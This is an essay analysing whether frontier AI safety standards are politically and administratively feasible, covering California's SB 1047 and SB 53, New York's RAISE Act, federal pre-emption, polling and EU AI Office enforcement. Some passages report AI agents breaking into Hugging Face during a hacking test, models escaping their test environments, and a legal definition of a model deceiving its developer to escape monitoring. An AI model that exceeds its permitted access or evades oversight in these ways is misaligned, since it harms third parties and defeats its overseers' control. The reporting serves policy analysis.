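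In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a US appeals court weighed two possible mistakes. If the Environmental Protection Agency wrongly refused to delay car emission limits, it might shut down much of the car industry. If it wrongly granted the delay, the air would be somewhat dirtier for a year. For the most dangerous AI capabilities, wrongly granting a delay may well be the worse mistake, because it could allow irreversible harm, while wrongly refusing one holds back a product. That is a good argument for strict deadlines where a valid test exists. Without a valid test, no one could tell whether a developer had met the deadline, so governments would do better to fund research on measurement first.

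## Tests of political acceptability

A technically feasible standard still needs people to vote for it, sign it or agree to follow it. Majone's rule that a claim of infeasibility must name a constraint also applies to political feasibility. He sorted political constraints into three groups.

Some political constraints come from limited resources, such as votes, money, expert staff and the attention of powerful people. For example, a bill's sponsor may have only 35 of the 41 votes it needs. Other constraints concern distribution, because the people whose consent matters will accept only certain ways of sharing costs and benefits. A governor might support safety testing but refuse a bill whose costs fall mainly on companies in her state. The rest come from institutional rules about who has to agree and by what majority.

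Skodvin (2007) explains in *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy* that an industry can block a policy only if some decision-makers represent its interests and those decision-makers can change the result. Economic weight was evidently not enough in Norway. When the country introduced a carbon dioxide tax, energy-intensive industries on the mainland obtained an exemption, but the offshore petroleum sector, which contributed much more to the economy, had to accept a rising tax during the 1990s.

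The voting rule determines how many opponents it takes to block a proposal. Under unanimity one is enough, and under a two-thirds rule it takes just over a third of the voters. Majone argued that a politically feasible decision must leave nobody worse off, but Skodvin points out that this holds only where everyone must consent. Majorities regularly pass laws that make some people worse off.

### Finding the constraint

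To apply Majone's demand, an analyst can first list every body that can block the standard, such as a legislative committee, a governor or a court, and then list who would bear its burdens and who would benefit. The analyst can then ask which provision each body objects to, and whether the standard would still be worth having without that provision.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), showed why it matters who pays and who gains. He asked whether a policy concentrates its costs and benefits on a few people or spreads them over many, and he expected a different kind of politics in each case:

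| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other | Entrepreneurial politics: organised losers face a public with little reason to act |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: organised winners face little resistance | Majoritarian politics: nobody has a strong reason to organise |

Frontier safety standards usually involve what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. A handful of developers would pay for the testing, and each can estimate its own costs. Everyone else gets a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe, so hardly anyone has much reason to lobby for the standards. Wilson thought that such policies pass when a skilled advocate mobilises public feeling, often after a scandal or a disaster. Another approach, which Skodvin takes from the economists Buchanan and Tullock, is to compensate those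 who pay. For AI developers, this might be a promise that one national law will replace many state laws.

The procedure is hard to apply when someone who can block a standard won't say which provision they object to. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate about HB 286, a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it never became law.

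A sponsor can't tell from the word "unfixable" what to change in a bill. The constraint was probably that Republican leaders in the Utah Senate did not want to defy a Republican president. Redrafting the bill would not change that, but an election might. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, defeated a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia will try again in the coming session. His victory shows that opposing the White House on AI did not end his career, though it doesn't show that voters cared about the bill.

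### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that aimed to stop the most expensive AI models from causing catastrophes. The state Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, so the constraint was Governor Gavin Newsom's approval rather than the legislature's. He vetoed the bill, and overriding him would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly.

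The vetoed California bill would have imposed costs on a few developers and on the companies that rent them computing power. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. After the veto, the state's Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom and claimed that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation", but the opening of its statement (CalChamber, 2024) does not identify a provision that would have done so.

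In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mostly criticised the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone had deployed the model in a high-risk setting or given it sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

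He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before passing a law, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not.

If the trigger had been the real constraint, a successful bill would have needed a different one. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept much the same trigger and changed the duties:

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
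|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and submit it to the attorney general | Publish it and follow it |
| Release | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to turn the model off | No such duty |
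| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days in most cases |
| Liability | State could sue over harm or an imminent threat | Fines for breaking the law's own duties |
| Oversight body | New Board of Frontier Models | No new board |
| Whistleblowers | Protection | Protection |

SB 53 kept the computation threshold that Newsom had criticised, and its revenue test concentrated the heaviest duties on even fewer companies. Its duties also apply whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk setting. It dropped the ban on release, the shutdown duty, the audits and the broader liability, none of which his message had singled out for criticism. This suggests that those duties, and the opposition to them, mattered more than his stated reasons. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that SB 53 became law only after significant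 changes that powerful AI developers had asked for.

There are other explanations. Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gave him some of the evidence he had wanted. A badly targeted trigger also does less damage when it leads to publishing documents than to a ban. Still, a drafter who had taken the veto message at face value would have spent the next year redesigning the trigger and might well have lost again. It is safer to compare a blocker's stated objection with what they have signed before.

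Supporters of SB 1047 thought its opponents had exaggerated what it required. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the required safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. If so, SB 53 kept the bill's core. It left out the state's power to prevent a release and the outside check on whether a developer's account was true.

### New York's RAISE Act

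New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor, Kathy Hochul, again had the deciding role, and she could do more than veto the bill. New York governors can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it afterwards, which in effect lets them propose their own text.

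Hochul proposed replacing nearly the whole bill with the wording of SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Skodvin lists this tactic, changing the set of alternatives, among the ways to influence a collective decision. The sponsors could no longer get their own bill, so in practice they had to choose between a version of California's law and no law.

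Negotiations restored some provisions of New York's RAISE Act. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large developers pay an assessment that funds oversight by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. But the final law omits the ban on release, and MultiState notes that it also lacks the third-party audits of earlier drafts. The amendment also redefined large developers, replacing a test based on computation with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) puts the revenue threshold at $500 million.

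Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 "on the basis of this agreement", according to her approval memo (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The Senate passed the amendments 58 to 1 (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

California's SB 53 had made this compromise easier to reach. A developer that already had to publish a safety framework in California could reuse most of it in New York, so complying with the second law cost much less than complying with the first. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and sponsors who wanted stronger safeguards. Both sides could turn to SB 53, which a Democratic governor had already signed and the largest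 companies had to follow anyway. The same precedent makes it harder for the next state to go further, because developers could point to any additional duty as a new cost.

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Technology companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

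In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Pre-emption without a federal standard looks like client politics, since a few developers would gain while everyone would lose protection. On Wilson's account, the ban should therefore have passed easily. Opposition from state governments may explain why it failed. They are well organised, and the ban would have imposed a concentrated loss on them by removing a power they were already using.

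Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Trump administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge these laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this.

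In May 2026, Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled on the suits against the original. A legal threat can evidently change a state's law even if the legal argument is doubtful.

In Congress, both sides had begun to bargain. A House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

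In July the same two members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the bill's narrower scope made little difference for frontier safety.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protected people more than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

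A federal floor would work well where laws differ only in how strict they are. If federal law required incident reports within seven days, New York could keep its 72-hour rule, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day rule. But if a state set a shorter deadline and defined "incident" more narrowly, someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective than the federal one, and companies would probably ask a court to do it.

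By early December the two sides still disagreed about who should set the rules, but less about whether to have any. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the CCIA, told a panel on December 1 that companies wanted a consistent national approach rather than pre-emption "for its own sake". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. In November the National Governors Association had proposed that Washington oversee risks of national and international scope and that states govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Catastrophic risk from frontier models would presumably go to Washington, so the governors may be less attached to laws like SB 53 than the general argument over state power suggests.

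The election gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate from January 2027. They can choose which bills reach a vote, and they will not bring up a pre-emption bill they dislike. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so a strong standard would still need support from at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

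### What the events of 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. This gave advocates the kind of event that Wilson thought entrepreneurial politics needs. They could now argue for an incident-reporting law without relying on hypothetical examples. Politicians from both parties responded. The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the election, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, partly to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

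The main federal bill predates the attack, however. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, and it already included audits. The attack also did not change the number of votes a bill needs.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, according to Reuters in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The call weakened the argument that the industry would not tolerate binding rules, since one of the companies that would have to comply was asking for them. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but it argued that year that such rules belonged at the federal level, so its position changed less than it seems. A company can sincerely want a national law and also hope it will replace stricter state laws.

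Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to host evaluators. Legislators could now cite the leaders of two frontier developers in favour of slowing down. But Anthropic had committed only to hosting evaluators, which it could do alone. The other two proposals depend on rivals and governments, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

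On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). California had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 to get it adopted, and New York's final law had none either. After signing the accord, the six companies could hardly claim that outside audits were unacceptable in principle, but they could still object to a government-chosen auditor, published results or penalties. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It may make a statute harder to pass, because opponents can now argue that companies have already solved the problem. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, so a veto remained likely.

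### What the polls measure

Public opinion affects a standard's chances of adoption only by influencing the people who can block it. Polls consistently find support for regulation, but the wording of the questions determines how much a legislator can learn from them.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 percent of adults in the same survey said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Keeping AI under human control is easy to support when the question mentions no trade-off. About half of adults also considered promoting innovation highly important,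 and the poll did not make them choose between innovation and human control.

Opinion already favoured regulation before the July attack, so these results may not be due to the attack alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May poll of registered voters, 40 percent thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37 percent thought it very urgent. The two polls used different questions, so comparing them can't show how much the attack changed people's minds.

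A poll question about a specific duty is more useful than a general one. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked whether people would support a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 68 percent would, including 64 percent of Republicans. This doesn't establish support for SB 1047, because the question didn't specify who would do the reviewing or whether the reviewer could stop a release, which were the points in dispute.

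The public has no settled view on pre-emption. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026. Asked whether the federal or state governments "should take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence", 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were not sure. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Industry could cite this result in favour of a national rule, but someone who wants Congress to take the lead may also want California to keep its law.

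Election polls can give different pictures of how much AI matters to voters, depending on the question. More than half of voters in a CBS News exit poll called AI data centres a major factor in their vote (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI drove only 1 percent of votes. Both findings can be true because a voter may consider data centres important and still care more about prices. A question about the main reason for a vote will therefore miss a concern that a question about major factors picks up.

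Opposition to data centres is also different from support for frontier safety. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment and only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A new member of Congress could satisfy many of these voters by restricting construction, without voting for a test of dangerous capabilities.

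### Should analysts discount proposals that look impossible?

One objection to judging political feasibility is that the judgement can make itself true. Suppose a bill needs 41 votes. Twenty-five legislators will support it whatever happens, and another 30 will support it only if they expect it to pass, because they don't want to anger donors over a bill that fails. If respected analysts predict failure, the bill gets 25 votes and fails. If they predict success, it gets 55 and passes.

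The recent history of AI audits supports this objection. In January 2026, advising Congress to give up on audits would have seemed realistic, because SB 53 did not require them and New York had just agreed to a law that didn't either. By the end of September, a bipartisan House bill included audits and six large companies had accepted an external auditor, at least on paper.

But optimistic predictions can't save every bill. If only 10 legislators in the example were waiting to see what others did, the bill could never get more than 35 votes and would fail. Pursuing it anyway would waste scarce support. A sponsor can ask for only so many favours, a legislative session has a fixed end, and a legislator who has taken a risk for a doomed bill may not take another one next year. California had no frontier safety law for a year after the veto of SB 1047, though a less ambitious bill might have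 passed in 2024.

A failed bill can also create support. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about catastrophic threats, and SB 53 followed within a year. It is hard to know whether SB 1047 made SB 53 possible or delayed it, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the sponsor had started with the weaker bill.

The objection is strongest against vague, permanent verdicts. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* separates a categorical test, which can rule a proposal out, from a comparative one, which ranks the proposals that remain. Very few AI standards fail the categorical test on political grounds, because elections and incidents can change most political constraints. For standards that pass, an analyst can estimate a probability over a stated period. Dror's *The Prediction of Political Feasibility* (1969) proposed doing this with the Delphi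 method, in which experts forecast separately, then revise their forecasts after seeing a summary of the others'.

A forecast for a federal ban on releasing untested models might give it a 5 percent chance of adoption by the end of 2028, on the grounds that the president would veto it and supporters would be at least 11 senators short of an override. A sponsor who reads this knows whose votes to seek, and will know that the estimate is out of date if the president changes his mind.

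## Tests of administrative workability

Once a legislature has adopted a standard, some body has to apply it. That body needs several things, and each calls for its own evidence:

| Need | Evidence that the body has it |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | A law that names the body and lets it demand information, test models and order changes |
| Staff who can judge the evidence | Filled posts, and past evaluations in which the staff found faults that the developer had missed |
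| Money | A budget or a fee on developers that covers the work for several years |
| Access to models and records | A completed test of an unreleased model, or records that a developer handed over on demand |
| A way to detect breaches | Cases in which the body found a breach that the developer had not announced |
| Penalties that deter | A maximum penalty that, after allowing for the chance of escaping it, exceeds what a developer could gain |
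| Speed | Past decisions that took less time than developers take to release a new model |

Most of this evidence concerns what a body has done. A new regulator won't have much of a record, so an analyst may have to rely on its powers and staffing, which are weaker evidence.

### Authority, staff and money

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists powers to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, and that the Commission can also restrict access to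 the European market. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. It employs more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. A separate unit handles regulation and compliance, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units at 71 people together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

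The EU AI Office has been slow to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in 2025 that the office had attracted some strong researchers but still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed the adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts now supports it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* blames the slow hiring on the EU's rigid pay scales, which can't match what AI companies offer. The research group Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports.

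The UK AI Security Institute has more technical staff but much less authority. It is a research body inside a government department and tests models by agreement with their developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also relies on agreements and has a much smaller budget.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), gives the state's Office of Emergency Services a narrower job. The office receives and reviews incident reports, collects developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and publishes anonymised totals every year. The Act gives it no power to test models or to see what developers have blacked out of published documents. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

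| Body | Staff and money | Powers over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Can demand documents, test models, order changes, restrict sales and impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | None; developers grant access voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10 million a year | None; developers grant access voluntarily |
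| California Office of Emergency Services | No staff or budget set by SB 53 | Receives reports; the Attorney General can sue |

The AI Office has the strongest powers but fewer than half as many technical specialists as the British institute, which has no powers. The two could partly make up for this by sharing results, but a developer that disliked how the AI Office used the British findings could stop giving the institute access.

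Funding from developers is more secure than a yearly budget that a legislature can cut. Under Illinois's new frontier safety law, each large developer pays an equal or proportionate share of what the state spends on administering the law. If that cost were $2 million a year and five developers shared it equally, each would pay $400,000.

### Access and detection

A legal right to examine a model is of little use without a safe place to do it. In September 2026 the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cited the German outlet Heise. Until they are ready, the AI Office probably has to test models on the developer's own systems or hire someone else to test them. Both options are workable, but a developer that runs the system can see which questions the evaluators ask.

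Regulators also need to know where to look. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes several channels the AI Office has set up for tips. Employees and contractors of a model's developer can report anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about that model's developer. The public has a complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, so it will do little for frontier safety.

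California relies heavily on developers to report their own incidents, and SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the Act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, an incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody, and a developer would have to report a similar attack only if it met the deception test, which is open to argument, or caused harm on a catastrophic scale.

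SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its main protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a breach would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it:

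*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability that the authority detects and penalises the breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain.

The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of yearly turnover, which is $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $60 million. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, so at the same chance of detection the expected penalty is $100,000. This developer takes in about $55 million a day, enough to cover the expected EU penalty in about a day and the expected California penalty in less than three minutes.

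Suppose the developer could release a new model a month early by skipping the required tests. If the model raised turnover by 10 percent, the extra month would bring in about $167 million. If half of that were profit, the developer would gain about $83 million. It would come out ahead even under the EU maximum, unless the chance of detection rose to about 14 percent. In California, even if detection were certain, the developer would pay $1 million for each violation. The statute has no rule for counting violations, but the Attorney General would have to prove more than 80 to cancel the gain.

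California legislators had considered larger penalties. An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with $500 million in computing costs, the maximum for a first violation would have been $50 million. SB 53's penalties also apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under the Act if it doesn't.

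These calculations assume the maximum fine, which regulators seldom start with. They also omit costs that could matter more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. If the developer earned a fifth of its turnover in Europe, a two-month suspension there would cost it about $667 million in sales, more than the maximum fine. Bad publicity may also deter a company trying to win cautious customers.

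The condition applies only to deliberate breaches. A developer that breaks a rule because it misunderstood its own model did not weigh the fine beforehand, although the possibility of a fine may have led it to spend more on understanding the model.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office planned a "constructive dialogue" with developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Researchers and civil society groups wanted the Office to use its enforcement powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of these groups, thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

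The office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked about the security of models, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

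When the office requests information, it must warn the company that an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer could lead to a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the office can then evaluate the model itself.

In mid-September, etailment linked formal requests to incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. The Commission's spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. By early October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

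This is a reasonable start for a new regulator, and 30 requests about training data suggest that the office can handle routine paperwork. They are weaker evidence that it can oversee frontier safety, because the actions reported by early December were requests and questions, not fines, recalls or completed model evaluations. A missing training-data summary is also easy to detect, because anyone can check whether the company has published one.

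### Can a regulator keep up with releases?

METR published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. A six-month investigation could therefore end with an order about a model that most customers had already stopped using. The order might still be useful if it changed how the developer tests its next model.

The consequences of delay depend on whether developers can release a model before the regulator decides. The AI Act does not make developers wait for approval, so a slow AI Office leaves a dangerous model on sale. If a law banned release until the regulator had finished, a slow regulator would hold back safe models, and developers would soon ask legislators to repeal the law.

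A simple estimate shows how many evaluators a regulator would need. If *N* is the number of covered releases a year, *d* the evaluator-days that each takes, *w* the working days per person and *f* the share of staff who do evaluations, the staff required is

*S* = *Nd* / (*wf*).

The following figures are assumptions chosen for illustration, except for the number of staff:

- Eight developers each make four covered releases a year, so *N* is 32.
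- Each release takes ten evaluators four weeks, or 200 evaluator-days.
- Each person works 200 days a year on evaluations, after holidays, training and meetings.
- The AI Office's safety unit has 40 people, and half of them test models while the rest manage investigations, write guidance and deal with developers.

The releases would need 6,400 evaluator-days a year, and the unit could supply 4,000. It could test about 20 of the 32 models, and would need 64 people to test them all. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

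| Covered releases a year | Evaluator-days per release | Staff required |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 200 | 24 |
| 32 | 200 | 64 |
| 32 | 400 | 128 |

The present unit would be large enough if the office tested only the dozen most important releases. If a thorough evaluation took twice as long as assumed, the office would need more than three times its present safety staff, though the 160 people Pour Demain recommended might be enough.

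Yearly totals also don't show when the work arrives. If three developers released models in the same month, testing them would take 600 evaluator-days, or almost two months for 20 evaluators. The office could shorten the queue by starting tests before release, reusing the developer's own results or skipping models that differ little from earlier ones. Each option requires the office to trust the developer more or get access to the model earlier.

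### Private auditors in Illinois and California

A government that can't hire enough evaluators can require developers to hire them. Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must commission an audit every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

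According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own safety framework. The audit therefore checks the developer's conduct, and a developer with a weak framework could pass it easily.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed version, requires the auditor to describe any material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. To protect trade secrets or security, it may also redact the copy it gives the state, so the Attorney General might have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important pages.

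Audits should make detection more likely, but the maximum penalty in Illinois is only $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If audits raised the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent, the expected penalty for a first violation would rise from $100,000 to $500,000, still very little for a company with $20 billion in turnover. Refusing an audit carries the same maximum penalty. An audit that took 500 days of work at $3,000 a day would cost $1.5 million, so in the first year a developer could save money by refusing and paying the fine. Most developers would probably comply anyway because a refusal would be public and embarrassing.

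California has regulated AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A developer may still want an audit because a court can consider it as evidence if someone later sues over harm, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

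According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Covered audits examine the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The agency can investigate complaints about auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General.

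### Who will do the audits, and who checks them

There may not be enough qualified auditors by 2028, when Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. A draft of California's SB 53 included audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the "nascent industry" time to grow, as another California State Assembly analysis explains.

Auditing AI developers would require few people. If eight developers each needed 500 days of auditing, 20 full-time auditors could do all the work. The difficulty is finding 20 people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them. Many people with the right experience got it at one of these companies and may still own shares in it.

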